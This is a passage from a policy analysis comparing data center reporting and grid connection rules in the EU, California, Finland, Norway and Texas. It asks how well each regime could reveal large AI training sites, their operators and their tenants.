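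EY's team blamed governments for some of the gaps. No country could give the team a full count of its data centers, Germany and the Netherlands sent their data late, and Ireland struggled to set up a collection system. Some operators also had trouble with the software, especially when uploading many sites at once. The team's other main explanation was colocation, where tenants often control the data about their servers and contracts forbid the landlord to pass it on without consent. Colocation explains missing answers better than missing sites, because a landlord doesn't need consent to report its own name, municipality and electricity meter reading.

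The reports that did arrive contained obvious errors. Average installed IT power was 17.1 MW, while the median was only 1.3 MW. The average energy consumption corresponds to a steady draw of

19.8 million kWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 2.3 MW,

or 13 percent of the average installed power, even with cooling included, against Epoch AI's 60 to 80 percent for AI data centers. A few operators probably entered watts where the form wanted kilowatts, since EY's team lists mistaken units among the likely causes of implausible values. After checking several ratios of this kind, it judged 76.8 percent of the reporting sites reliable.

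Doubts about the data have persisted. Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) found that worries about confidentiality had compromised the second round of data. The Netherlands published its data earlier and more openly than any other member state. But in the Dutch data that Uptime Institute examined in 2025, 27 percent of facilities gave no figures for total and IT energy use, and those facilities held 48 percent of the reported floor space.

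### Public labels from 2027

On 21 September 2026 the European Commission published a second regulation, the *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026). It takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within a two-month review period. Every data center that has filed its data will receive an electronic label by 15 August 2027 and a new one each year.

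The label will grade how efficiently a site uses energy and water. InfoCom reports that it will not show the site's total electricity consumption, and that anything not on the label stays confidential. The European Commission's March draft, *EU data centre labelling scheme draft annexes* (2026), also put the site's name, type, operator and location on the label. If the final version keeps these, anyone will be able to look up a known data center and see whether it has reported. A site without a label might be exempt because it is small or serves only defense or civil protection, but a journalist or a local council could ask why it has none.

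Planned sites may join voluntarily. Their operators submit the efficiency they expect to reach after two calendar years of operation, and must replace this forecast with real figures from the first year of running. Some operators might want the label to advertise an efficient design, but those who want to keep a project quiet can wait.

In *The fallacy of sustainable Generative AI*, Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2026) object to grading sites by ratios. If an operator doubles both its computers and its cooling, the site uses twice as much energy but keeps its grade, because its ratio of total to IT energy stays the same. They argue that large AI companies can report excellent ratios for enormous sites, and that keeping those ratios low encourages further expansion, to the detriment of local electricity and water supplies. The expansion argument is partly speculative, as they do not estimate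 when efficiency gains would run out. The arithmetic is sound, though, so the label will give no information about the size of a cluster.

The Commission is also consulting until 14 December 2026 on minimum performance standards for new and retrofitted data centers. Mondaq's *Data Centres* forecasts a regulation in the second quarter of 2027. Standards would give the EU its first power to hold a site to what its operator declares. The Commission has yet to write the text that will determine whether an authority could stop a site from opening or only penalize it.

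### California's AB 1577

California's governor signed Assembly Bill 1577 on the same day that the Commission published its rating rules. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, modelled it on the European system, according to GovTech's *Lawmakers Renew Push to Track Data Center Impacts*. A committee analysis, the California Legislature's *AB 1577*, shows that an earlier version used the European threshold of 500 kW of IT equipment. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1577* (2026), excludes facilities with an electrical capacity below 10 MW, which is enough for about 7,100 H100s.

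The higher threshold removes most data centers from the list but few AI training sites. In the first European round, only 8 percent of the sites that reported a usable size were above 10 MW. The exemptions may matter more for AI. The law exempts publicly owned facilities, publicly funded research or national security facilities, and telecommunications companies' facilities, so a large cluster at a state university would not be listed.

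The "owner or operator" must report. The law defines this as whoever oversees daily operations for the entire facility, "regardless of the individual parties that may rent or host equipment". A landlord who hires another firm to run the building is therefore not the "owner" under this definition. When several companies share a site, only the one that runs the whole facility must report, and tenants have no duty of their own.

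Operators must file a declaration in two cases. The first is when they apply for a discretionary permit, which the local government may refuse on its own judgment, to build or run a data center. They must then give the city or county their best estimates of yearly energy use, electricity generated on the site, and noise at the property boundary. The local government may use these estimates in planning and environmental review. The law does not require it to send them to the state, so the state does not gain a list of planned sites. Operators need not file the estimates where local zoning allows a data center without a discretionary permit.

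The second trigger is energization, when the site first receives power. The operator must then give the California Energy Commission, the state's energy planning agency, the following information:

- the data center's name, its street addresses, the operator's contact details and the date operations began
- total floor area and the area that IT equipment occupies
- expected peak capacity, as stated in the request for a grid connection
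- expected generation on the site, including backup generators

At least once a year after that, the operator reports its maximum load, installed IT capacity, total energy use and the ratio of total to IT energy, normally broken down by month. It also reports fuel burned, batteries, refrigerants and any agreement to reduce demand when the grid is short of power. California asks for a more exact location and a finer breakdown over time than the EU does, but it does not ask for information on servers, storage or data traffic.

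The text is less clear about data centers that already have power. It requires the identifying details "upon energization" and after any substantive change, but a site that has run for years already has power and may not change substantively. The yearly report more clearly covers existing sites because it is due at least annually "following energization". The Energy Commission decides how and when data centers report, and will presumably ask existing sites for both the identifying details and the yearly report. It must start using the data in its energy policy report for 2029.

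Each year the Energy Commission must publish the data in anonymous, aggregated form. Neither it nor a local government may disclose information in a way that reveals the energy consumption of "a specific data center customer". An official could therefore release the total consumption of a building with fifty tenants, but releasing the total for a building with one tenant would probably break the law, because it would reveal that tenant's consumption. This makes the protection strongest for the large single-tenant sites where AI companies train their models. The law does not give similar protection to names, addresses and floor areas, so someone might obtain them through a public records request unless the operator can point to another exemption.

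Unlike Warner's bill, which sets a penalty of $100,000 a day, AB 1577 has no penalty for failing to report. It also creates no new power to refuse a site. A city could perhaps treat a permit application without the estimates as incomplete, but the law gives the Energy Commission no similar way to make a data center that is already running report. The poor response in Europe suggests that the lack of enforcement may become a problem.

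### The dispute over disclosure

Operators' main argument for secrecy is that the data would help competitors. California's legislature accepted this argument and wrote into the law that public access had to be limited to protect confidential and proprietary information. The EU regulation treats every figure about an individual site as a commercial interest. According to the headline of an April 2026 Guardian report cited by Onitiu and colleagues, American technology companies successfully lobbied the EU to keep data center emissions secret.

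The argument is stronger for some figures than for others. A rival who saw the monthly load of a single-tenant hall would learn when an AI company switched on its new chips and how busy they were. A site's yearly water use, or its ratio of total to IT energy, reveals much less. A large data center's address is hardly secret, since its neighbours already know it. Neither law distinguishes between more and less sensitive data, although the European label will make the efficiency grades public.

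Operators can also object to disclosure on security grounds. On the European form, they report how much backup each site has for its power and cooling, which would be useful to a saboteur. This is a reason to withhold the answers on backup, and perhaps the exact location of some sites, but not a total for energy or water.

Collecting the data also costs money. DIGITALEUROPE (2024), a technology industry association, asked the Commission to limit the first year's reports to the directive's own list of indicators because the legal position was uncertain. The Commission did not do so, but it let operators omit many of the energy and water figures in the first round if they could not measure them for technical reasons. On AB 1577, Hoodline's *East Bay lawmaker puts power hungry data centers on notice* (2026) reports that industry groups would rather leave some questions of reporting and cost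 to utilities, through their studies before connecting a site and the rates they charge. Utilities already have much of the information, but they have no duty to give the public a statewide picture, and in a colocation building they would normally know the operator but not the tenants.

The first reason for disclosure is planning, since even the total capacity of Europe's data centers is uncertain. InfoCom gives the Commission's figure of 12 gigawatts for 2025, while the Eunews article reports over 50.5 gigawatts for the sites in Data Center Map a year later. Growth in one year cannot explain a fourfold difference, so the directory may well include capacity that companies have announced but not built. Confidential reports would be enough to correct the total, but they would not help residents who want to know how a particular site will affect their water supply or electricity bills. In California,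 those residents' main source will be the estimates filed with the local government.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, wants the public to know who is behind each project as well. Its *Require Comprehensive Reporting* proposes a public federal database of all data center projects in the United States, regardless of size. Before a site opens, the database would list every company involved, including developers, shell companies, financiers and "data center operators and/or end users", and give forecasts of water and energy use, emissions and jobs. Federal agencies could suspend or revoke permits if the disclosure was inadequate. Once the site was running, a company that failed to disclose would lose its permit or operating licence, the most severe penalty of an approval system, even though the proposal is otherwise for a register.

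This would close the gap that the European and Californian laws leave around tenants, although "and/or" might let a developer name only the operator. It would not provide information about the chips. It would also harm businesses more than the existing laws do, because customers' names are among the things a colocation company most wants to keep from its competitors, and a tenant may have its own reasons for not announcing where it trains its models. A confidential list of tenants would avoid most of this harm and still be useful to a regulator, but it would not give residents the information AI Now wants them to have.

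Industry groups have also resisted milder steps. DIGITALEUROPE's *Position paper on rating and reporting scheme for data centres* (2026) calls performance standards premature and warns that they could distort the market. Peters (2026), in *EU's First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities*, published by the trade group CCIA, objects to the labels. The point about geography is fair, since a site in southern Spain needs more cooling than one in northern Sweden, but the database already records how warm each site's climate is, so a label could allow for it. The poor quality of the first reports supports the claim that standards are premature, but the industry's own members filed many of those reports.

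### Both rules on the example campus

Suppose that the example campus stood first in the EU and then in California:

| | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Operator | Operator |
| Threshold | 500 kW of installed IT equipment | 10 MW of electrical capacity |
| Hall A, running | Yearly report, with the municipality | Yearly report with monthly figures; street address |
| Hall B, planned | Nothing until it has run; a label is voluntary | Estimates to the city or county with the permit application; report to the Energy Commission once it has power |
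| Tenant's name | No | No |
| Number and type of chips | No | No |
| Power to refuse | None | None beyond existing permit powers |

Both laws easily cover Hall A. As under Warner's bill, an official could estimate the number of chips from the power figures, but would first have to guess that the hall held AI chips. The clue might be low data traffic in Europe, or a load that hardly changed from month to month in California. Neither register would identify the AI company that rents the hall.

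Neither authority knows about Hall B yet. In California, the city or county would receive an energy estimate when the operator applied for the permit. The Energy Commission would learn the hall's peak capacity only once the hall had power, although the operator had already given the grid company that figure in its connection request. Texas, by contrast, bases its rules on the connection request. In the EU, the operator's first report on a hall that opened on 1 January 2028 would be due by 15 May 2029. By then, the hall's tenant could have completed about twenty training runs of 10²⁶ operations each.

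If the AI company ran the campus itself, however, it would be the operator, and both authorities would have its name. The two laws are therefore better at identifying companies that build their own data centers than companies that rent them. A legislature could easily correct this by adding the tenant's name to the form, since the operator already knows who signed the lease. A bill in Finland would create a wider register than the EU's. Collecting the number of chips would be harder, because European colocation operators have had trouble getting even ordinary server data from their tenants.

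## Finland's bill and Norway's register

On 29 October 2026, Finland's government sent Parliament a bill, HE 282/2026 vp, that would put running, half-built and planned data centers on one national register. The government wants to know about a new data center before construction starts, whereas the European Commission and California's Energy Commission don't hear about one until it has power. The National Emergency Supply Agency, which prepares the country for wars and other disruptions, would keep the register. The bill was still a proposal on 1 December. It is meant to take effect on 1 April 2027, but it will lapse if Parliament has not finished with it by the parliamentary election that month.

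Dozens of data centers are under construction in Finland and companies plan about 100 more, according to media reports cited in Xinhua's *Finland drops planned financial support for data centers* (2026). Google alone has announced that it will invest €13 billion over two years in data centers and supporting infrastructure. Dawn.fi's *Hallitus esittää datakeskusrekisterin perustamista* (2026) quotes Sakari Puisto, the minister of economic affairs, as saying that the government needs better information to judge how these sites will affect the electricity system and prices, and that it can then consider possible measures.

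The government first planned to tie the register to a subsidy. Maaseudun Tulevaisuus' *Hallitus linjasi* reported that in May it was preparing a ten-year tax refund, worth up to €30 million a year, for data centers that registered. The government dropped the refund on 1 September. The finance minister said Finland no longer needed tax subsidies to attract data centers. Within days the ministry asked for comments on the draft register law, according to Suomenmaa's *Ministeriö pyytää lausuntoja datakeskusrekisteriä koskevasta hallituksen esityksestä* (2026). Companies had lost their main financial reason to register, so the law has to rely on orders and fines.

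### Which sites count, and who declares them

The duty would begin at 0.5 MW of planned or installed IT power demand, which is the EU's figure and enough for about 390 H100s. Legal 500's *Data Centre Register Proposal* (2026) notes that this threshold refers to the IT equipment, not the capacity of the grid connection. The word "planned" makes the Finnish threshold stricter than the European one, because machines the company intends to install would count from the start.

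The bill would count buildings in the same overall project together, along with known expansions, according to the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Finland Proposes New Data Center Register* (2026). A developer planning four buildings of 0.2 MW each would have to declare the project before starting on the first. An article on Mondaq about the September draft describes the buildings to be added together as "technically and functionally integrated". If the bill keeps that test, an owner might argue that two neighbouring halls with separate power and network lines are separate data centers. Owners could also dispute when an expansion becomes "known", since a company may own the next field for years before disclosing any plans for it. These questions matter more to small hosting companies than to AI developers, since Hall A alone is 110 times the threshold.

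Smaller data centers could register voluntarily, though it is hard to see why many would.

The operator makes the declaration. If the site has no operator when the declaration is due, the owner must make it. This rule matters more for planned sites than for running ones, because a developer may secure land and electricity before looking for an operator or a buyer for the whole project. The draft defined the owner broadly, as the direct owner of the data center or of the property, building or other asset comprising it, so even an empty plot with a grid agreement would have someone responsible for declaring it.

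### What the agency would learn

Legal 500 gives the fullest account of what the bill asks for, and the Mondaq article lists the similar contents of the draft. Most of the facts fall into four groups:

- the companies: the one carrying out the project, the owner, the operator, and whoever controls them
- the site: location, intended use, capacity, and the timetable for building and expanding it
- resources: electricity and water use, a forecast of electricity demand for the next five years, backup power, waste heat, and whether the site can reduce its load when the grid is short
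- security: whether the companies fall under NIS2 (the EU's cybersecurity directive), the countries from which staff maintain or administer the equipment remotely, and any duty to disclose information under the law of a country outside the EU

The question about control covers more than the owner and operator fields on the European form. A data center project often belongs to a company set up for that project alone, whose name doesn't show who controls it. Finland's security service told the news agency STT in June that authoritarian states such as China and Russia have many reasons to want stakes in Finnish data centers, including opportunities for illegal cyber-espionage. It was commenting on a different bill, about foreign investment, but the register would supply some of the same information about sites that are already running.

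The summaries of the bill mention neither chips nor tenants. A site's "intended use" might show that it is for AI, but not necessarily whose chips it holds. The question about remote administration is also harder to answer for a colocation building, where the operator's technicians may manage the cooling from Helsinki while the tenant's engineers manage the servers from California. If the question covers only the operator's staff, the agency would miss the people with access to the servers.

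Companies would have to keep their declarations up to date. They would have 60 days to report a change of owner, control or operator, and 30 days to report that a project or data center has started, paused, restarted or ended. They would generally have to report significant changes in size or nature before making them, with exemptions for some changes in IT power. Reports of pauses and endings would keep abandoned projects from staying on a register of planned sites and inflating forecasts.

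Fees set by a later decree would pay for the register. Hannes Snellman cites the government's estimate of about €10,000 in total costs for each company that files. If every company faced the same cost, it would come to €20 per kilowatt of IT power for a site at the threshold and about 5 cents per kilowatt for Hall B, so it would be negligible for developers of large AI sites.

The agency would publish a quarterly summary without confidential information, and the first is due by 30 September 2027. It would share data on individual sites only with designated public bodies and electricity grid operators that need it for their legal duties. This is more useful than the European arrangement to people planning power lines, but no more useful to people who live near the sites.

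### When a company must declare a planned site

Between September and October, the government changed the most important date in the law. It also delayed the law's start by three months but kept the deadline for existing sites.

| | September draft | October bill |
|---|---|---|
| Planned site | After the investment decision and before construction | Within 30 days of the grid connection agreement, and in any case before construction |
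| Site with a grid agreement, not yet under construction, when the law takes effect | As for any planned site | By 30 June 2027 |
| Site running or under construction when the law takes effect | By 30 June 2027 | By 30 June 2027 |
| Change of owner, control or operator | Generally within 30 days | Within 60 days |
| Significant change in size or nature | Generally within 30 days | Generally in advance |
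| Law takes effect | 1 January 2027 | 1 April 2027 |

An investment decision is good evidence that a project is serious, so a register based on it would contain few speculative projects. But companies make these decisions internally. A board may approve the land in one year, the building in the next and the computers in a third, and outsiders cannot tell which vote counted as the investment decision. The draft also did not limit how many days a company could wait after the decision, so it could have waited until just before construction began. By then it would have ordered equipment and signed contracts, and the grid company might have spent years preparing for a load that the supply agency did not know about.

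A grid connection agreement is dated and the network company holds a copy, so the developer cannot easily pretend that it hasn't signed. The developer is also unlikely to delay signing just to avoid a form, since it might lose its place on the grid. If network companies receive the register's data for their own work, they could also notice when a customer is missing from it, a check that the European database has lacked.

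The timing of the grid agreement also matters for electricity planning. Fingrid, which runs Finland's main transmission grid, said in August that projects with connection agreements would raise the country's electricity use by nearly 40 percent over its 2025 level if companies built them all in full, according to Maaseudun Tulevaisuus' *Datakeskusten sääntelyä vaativa kansalaisaloite etenee eduskuntaan*. That figure includes electric boilers, the other main source of growth, and some data centers that will never open. The register would at least list a company, a timetable and a five-year forecast for each data center, which officials could compare with what actually happens.

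The register would still leave out projects that have requested a grid connection but not yet received one. These many requests add up to a very large total because developers ask for the maximum that a site might ever need. Excluding them makes the register more realistic but gives less advance warning. A separate bill could reduce that warning further. It would replace first come, first served with four priority groups for new grid connections, according to Hannes Snellman's *Finland’s Data Center Regulatory Landscape* (2026). Data centers would mostly fall into the second and third groups, where network companies would consider applications only twice a year. Developers would then sign their agreements later, and declarations might reach the supply agency in two waves a year.

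A grid agreement is also a poor signal when a site needs no new connection. For example, a company might take over a closed factory with a large power supply and fill it with servers. The rule that a company must declare before construction is meant to catch such cases, but it works less well when the owner only replaces the old machines with server racks, because it is not obvious which day would count as the start of construction.

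Representative McIver's bill in the United States would require disclosure at least 180 days before the electricity agreement, whereas Finland's would allow it up to 30 days after. The American deadline would give a town time to object while the developer can still withdraw at little cost. The Finnish deadline would let the agency check the disclosure against a signed agreement and avoid recording negotiations that fail. The later deadline seems better for a register meant to inform planners.

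The new date matters most for projects that already have grid agreements. The bill requires a company with a grid agreement but no investment decision to declare by 30 June 2027, which the draft would not have done, so the first edition of the register would include all projects with agreements. Projects that sign after the law takes effect have less time. A developer that signs on 2 April 2027 must file by 2 May, eight weeks before the deadline for data centers already in operation.

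### Registration without a power to refuse

The supply agency could not use a declaration to approve a project, block it or attach conditions to it. It could not enter a data center to check what the operator had written, or suspend a site that refused to register. It could order the operator to file or correct a declaration by a certain date and back the order with a conditional fine, which is more than California's law provides. The agency would set the amount of the fine in advance, and the operator would owe it only if it ignored the order. An operator that forgot to register would therefore pay nothing extra if it complied when the agency wrote to it.

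The weak powers fit the government's stated purpose of gaining an overview, and its wish to keep investors. On the day the government announced the end of the subsidy plan, Prime Minister Petteri Orpo still called Finland "a very attractive country" for data centers, though he added that electricity supply had to be sufficient. Projects would still need a building permit and any other required permits, so a power to refuse registration would have added another hurdle. The agency would also have had to develop standards for judging data centers.

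The lack of inspections is harder to justify. Inspectors who can only look would not delay a project, and Finland has accepted the idea of inspecting data centers elsewhere. The Finnish Government's *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle laiksi energiatehokkuuslain muuttamisesta* (2024), a bill to put the EU's energy rules into national law, proposed giving the Energy Authority the right to inspect data centers of 500 kW or more. The supply agency, without that right, would have to check declarations against other documents, such as building permits, grid agreements and the operator's yearly filing for the EU database. That may well be enough for electricity and ownership, but it would be a poor way to count chips if Finland ever wanted to.

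The government's separate draft law on foreign investment, which was out for comment this summer, would create a real power to refuse data centers. Foreign investors, including those from other EU countries, would need permission for data centers with a potential electrical capacity of at least 100 MW, and could face a penalty for going ahead without it. The supply agency would decide in the first stage and the economic ministry in the second, according to Maaseudun Tulevaisuus' *Hallitus ajaa datakeskushankkeita valvottaviksi*. Business groups criticized the definitions as too broad. The Confederation of Finnish Industries accepted the aims but warned that an unclear scope and unpredictable procedures would make Finland less competitive, and associations of energy, technology and data center companies raised similar concerns.

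If both laws pass, the agency that runs the register, where it cannot refuse a registration, would also run a screening procedure with broad power to refuse applications. For a large foreign-owned project, the promise that registration is harmless would then be true only in a narrow sense, because a company that described its ownership differently in the register and in its application for permission could expect questions. The grid bill would have a similar effect. It would rank applicants partly by what the site is for and how flexible its load is, and network companies could compare those claims with the register. Companies would therefore have a reason to keep their statements consistent, though not necessarily to make them honest.

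A citizens' initiative for firmer control of data centers has collected the 50,000 signatures it needs to go before Parliament. It calls for conditions and limits on connecting data centers to the grid and running them, and for a special charge to compensate for the environmental damage they cause and the resources they use. Its sponsors complain that no single body oversees data centers as a whole and that municipalities largely decide where they are built. The register would partly address the first complaint, since one agency would have a complete overview of data centers but no authority over them. A municipality that received the data could perhaps use them in its planning decisions. The initiative will lapse if Parliament does not deal with it before the election.

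### Norway's communications register

Norway also has a register of data centers, but its communications authority keeps it. In April 2024 the Norwegian government proposed a new Electronic Communications Act that would also cover data centers. Until then Norway had few legal requirements specific to them, and none in the existing communications law, as Songe-Møller and Storesund explained on the law firm Schjødt's website. They argue that the industry needs a solid legal framework because it is the basis of the country's digital infrastructure.

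The choice of authority affects what a register is useful for. A communications regulator mainly wants networks and services to keep running, and would want to know who is responsible when a data center fails or someone breaks into it. Finland's supply agency also cares about security, but its register would serve power line planners too, which is why the agency asks for five years of electricity forecasts on its form. Neither kind of authority has much reason to ask how many AI chips a hall contains.

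Registration has not ended the argument over data centers in Norway. Digi.no's *Regjeringen vil stramme inn regler for datasentre* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the government was preparing a white paper with stricter rules, and the Socialist Left Party wanted to stop data centers completely until the rules were in place. Puisto has described a similar order for Finland, with information first and measures perhaps later. An operator might reasonably suspect that a register without powers will later be given some. But in Finland the worry about electricity came before the register, and a government could restrict data centers without one, though it would know less about the consequences.

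### The example campus in Finland

If the example campus stood in Finland, its operator would have to declare both halls by 30 June 2027, Hall A because it is running and Hall B because it has a grid agreement. The halls would probably count as one project with a combined 237 MW of IT power. The September draft would have required the operator to declare only Hall A by that date, unless the agency treated Hall B as a known expansion of it. If the investors did not commit to Hall B until March 2028 and construction began in June, the operator could have waited until that spring to declare it.

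Finland's bill would provide information much earlier than the European database. For a hall that opened at the start of 2028, the first European report would arrive almost two years after the Finnish deadline. The Finnish agency would know in advance that Hall B was meant to draw 200 MW, when it was due to open, and who controlled the company behind it. The agency would also hear within 30 days of construction starting, and again within 30 days of the hall beginning to run.

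The agency could not stop any of this. If the investment law had passed as drafted, a foreign operator would need permission for Hall B because it is above 100 MW. Hall A, at 60 MW, would be below the threshold even if it were a new project. A Finnish operator could build either hall without this permission.

As in the EU and California, the AI company that rents the campus might not appear on the form. If a competitor replaced it and moved its own chips into the same halls, the owner, operator and power demand would stay the same, and the operator would apparently have nothing to report.

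## Texas: deciding which planned data centers are real before connecting them

Texas screens projects when a developer asks for a grid connection, and can refuse them. This is earlier than in Finland, whose register would start with projects that already have a connection agreement. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) operates the grid that serves most of the state, and the Public Utility Commission of Texas sets the conditions for connecting to it.

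In the summer of 2026 ERCOT had requests for about 474 gigawatts (GW) of new demand, roughly 90 percent of it from data centers. According to *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026), the queue held more than 1,800 projects, and the grid's record peak demand was 91 GW. Officials did not expect companies to build all of this. In June the commission's chairman, Thomas Gleeson, said that "a lot of that load will not actually come here," as quoted in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026).

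### Why companies request more power than they will use

*From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps for connecting a data center to the grid. A developer looks for land and financing and tells the grid operator how much power it wants. The operator works through the plan with the developer, checks whether lines and substations can carry the load at the yearly peak, and signs an agreement. After construction, the two sides test the connection before the site takes power. Building a data center typically takes 18 to 36 months, but the grid work can take five to ten years. Getting from planning to connection takes 2.5 years in Dallas, compared with seven in Virginia and ten in Amsterdam.

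Grid operators have traditionally handled requests in order of arrival, so an early place in the queue is valuable, and until recently it cost little to hold. A company that wants one 200 MW campus can request power at four sites, see which utility answers first and withdraw the other three requests. Until then, the queue includes 800 MW of demand for that campus. Similarly, three landlords who each hope to house the same AI company may file three requests for one set of computers.

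Power plants have a longer record in American interconnection queues than data centers do. By the end of 2025, developers had withdrawn about 76 percent of the generating capacity requested between 2000 and 2020, and only 13 percent was running, according to *The U.S. Interconnection Queue System* (Heidari 2026). The withdrawal rate for data centers may be higher or lower, but their developers have the same reason to apply early and decide later. When developers withdraw, the grid operator has to redo its studies, and the remaining developers may have to pay a larger share of the upgrades, which can lead some of them to withdraw too.

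### What Senate Bill 6 requires

Texas responded in 2025 with a law that makes it more expensive to hold a place in the queue. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* covers anyone who requests a new or larger connection where the total load at one site would exceed 75 MW. The commission may lower this threshold but not raise it. The law firm behind Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation* explains the entry requirements as a way for ERCOT to judge which load is likely to become "real". An applicant must:

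- pay at least $100,000 for the first study of its effect on the grid
- show that it controls the land through ownership, a lease or another legal interest
- make a financial commitment, for example a deposit for each megawatt
- disclose any similar request in Texas whose approval would lead it to change, delay or withdraw this one

Once connected, it must also disclose backup generators that can serve at least half of the site's demand.

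Disclosing duplicate requests is the most direct remedy for an inflated queue, but it has gaps. The rule covers only requests in Texas, so a developer choosing between Dallas and Virginia does not have to disclose the Virginia request. Landlords competing for the same tenant have nothing to disclose, since each has filed only one request. Applicants may also anonymize competitively sensitive details, which makes it harder for ERCOT to match duplicate requests made to different utilities. Still, Texas was early to check for duplicates. Song and colleagues compare nine grid operators and list only ERCOT as already screening for multiple applications, though they have no entry for six of the others.

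The deposit is more of a deterrent than the $100,000 fee, which will not deter the developer of a campus that costs billions. Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) reports that most large projects had to put up $50,000 per megawatt, or $10 million for a 200 MW hall, by 24 July 2026 to enter Batch Zero, ERCOT's first group study. In a group study, ERCOT examines all projects of 75 MW or more together. Officials told the trade publication Utility Dive that ERCOT's earlier project-by-project evaluation had become "lengthy and repetitive".

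The commission then had to decide how much a developer should lose by withdrawing. In March 2026 it proposed keeping 80 percent of whatever remained of the deposit after the utility's costs, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). Such a penalty discourages speculative requests, but it also gives a developer that has already paid a reason to stay in the queue and hope for a customer. After objections from lawmakers and industry, the commission adopted a milder rule in September, dropping a non-refundable connection fee and giving projects more time to start taking power, according to DiGangi's *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (2026).

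The commission is still working on a standard contract between utilities and large customers and is taking comments on it until 14 December. According to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, the contract would require data on water and energy use, allow ERCOT and commission staff to audit that data, and let ERCOT give unused capacity to another customer in some cases. The Public Utility Commission of Texas (2025) also opened a separate project to consider which requests ERCOT should include in its demand forecasts. That project may help planning more than the rules on applicants, because ERCOT can leave a doubtful data center out of its forecast without proving that it isn't real.

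SB 6 also provides two ways to reduce demand during a power shortage. When ERCOT has used nearly all the reserves it can buy on the market, it may have large customers with backup generators run them or cut their consumption. If controlled blackouts follow, utilities must be able to cut off large customers that connected to the high-voltage grid after 31 December 2025, except certain critical industrial and natural gas sites. ERCOT may use these powers only in an emergency, so it cannot use them against a data center just for making a false declaration.

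### The pause of August 2026

On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott (2026) ordered the commission and ERCOT to verify and audit all data centers in the connection process before approving any more, and to deny connection to any that did not comply. He cited the failure of some data centers to answer the commission's survey of water and power use, conducted under the state budget law. ERCOT suspended Batch Zero the same day and stopped letting data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more start drawing power.

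ERCOT divided the work into two audits, according to Mondaq's *Texas Large Load Interconnection Update*. The first checks the statements developers made to qualify projects of 75 MW or more for Batch Zero. ERCOT will remove a project if a statement was materially false or the developer does not reply in time. The second is a survey of all computing projects of 25 MW or more that do not yet have power, whether or not they applied for Batch Zero. It has more than 250 questions about topics such as tax breaks, power supply, water, cooling, effects on neighbours, and who owns and controls the project.

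Data centers that were already running did not have to answer the survey. The governor's letter sets no minimum size, but ERCOT's thresholds excluded small projects. According to National Law Review, the survey may also have exempted sites that run entirely on their own power and projects in about 50 counties outside the ERCOT grid, including El Paso and parts of the Panhandle.

Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that ERCOT had answers from 93 percent of 465 projects by 5 November, and the figure had reached 95 percent by early December. That is far above the EU register's 35 percent, although the comparison is rough because ERCOT was writing to companies that had already applied to it. But the threat of losing a connection probably explains much of the difference, since some Texas data centers had not answered the commission's earlier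 survey.

ERCOT had not published its findings by 3 December. They were due by 10 December, and the commission planned to discuss them on 17 December. The best evidence so far is ERCOT's provisional sorting of Batch Zero projects in September. The totals are from National Law Review, and the averages are calculated from them.

| Provisional group | Projects | Total demand | Average project |
|---|---|---|---|
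| Top tier ("base load") | 204 | 66.4 GW | about 325 MW |
| Second tier ("studied load") | 158 | 127.9 GW | about 810 MW |
| Excluded from Batch Zero | 373 | 302.2 GW | about 810 MW |

Only 13 percent of this demand reached the top tier. The excluded projects were on average two and a half times as large as those in the top tier, so a few very large requests account for much of the queue's size. A developer with a real customer could fail to qualify in time, so exclusion does not prove that a project isn't real. The top tier alone would add demand equal to almost three-quarters of the grid's record peak. The three groups total slightly more than the 474 GW reported in August but contain fewer than half of the 1,800 projects, so the two counts cannot cover the same set of requests.

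On 21 September Abbott also told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, which issues air pollution permits, to stop permitting data centers until ERCOT finished its review. The agency resumed permitting on 16 November, before ERCOT had reported. Kern writes that the first permit appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project. National Law Review found no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted the pause on grid connections, although some headlines had described the whole freeze as over. The pause may well continue under Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in the 3 November election, takes office on 19 January and has promised a moratorium until lawmakers pass new rules.

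Residents may not learn much about individual projects from the audit. ERCOT had promised to keep survey answers confidential and publish only totals. It then asked the developers of more than 400 projects for permission to publish each project's energy and water use, noise levels and coordinates. Only six had agreed by 3 December, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT offered to publish a project's county instead of its coordinates, but it will not publish a list of the projects that refused.

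### Federal rules on connection and cost

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity transmission between states, found in June 2026 that most grid operators' rules for large customers were inadequate. It ordered the six regional grid operators under its authority to report within 30 days on whether they would have enough power for large loads. It gave them another 30 days to defend their connection rules or propose new ones, and later extended that second deadline for five of them. Texas's grid operator, ERCOT, is not among the six because its grid lies within the state and largely outside FERC's authority over rates. The orders do not require data centers to file anything.

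In several incidents in 2024 and 2025, more than a gigawatt of data center load disconnected from the grid within seconds, which can destabilize the supply for everyone else. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets technical standards for the grid, issued its highest level of alert in May 2026, for only the third time in its history. It then created a mandatory registration category for large computing loads, Heidari reports. NERC is concerned with how these sites behave electrically, not with what their chips compute.

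On 3 December President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, H.R. 2347. Section 2107 sets the policy that owners and operators of computing sites "bear the full cost of any electric service that they require", as quoted in Altcoinlog's *Trump signs law making crypto miners pay for grid expansion* (2026). A utility may not pass the extra cost of serving such a site on to other retail customers. Before building anything for the site, the utility must obtain a financial guarantee or a contribution, according to Libnanews' *Trump signe la réforme énergétique*. If the data center leaves early, its owner or operator still owes the unpaid costs.

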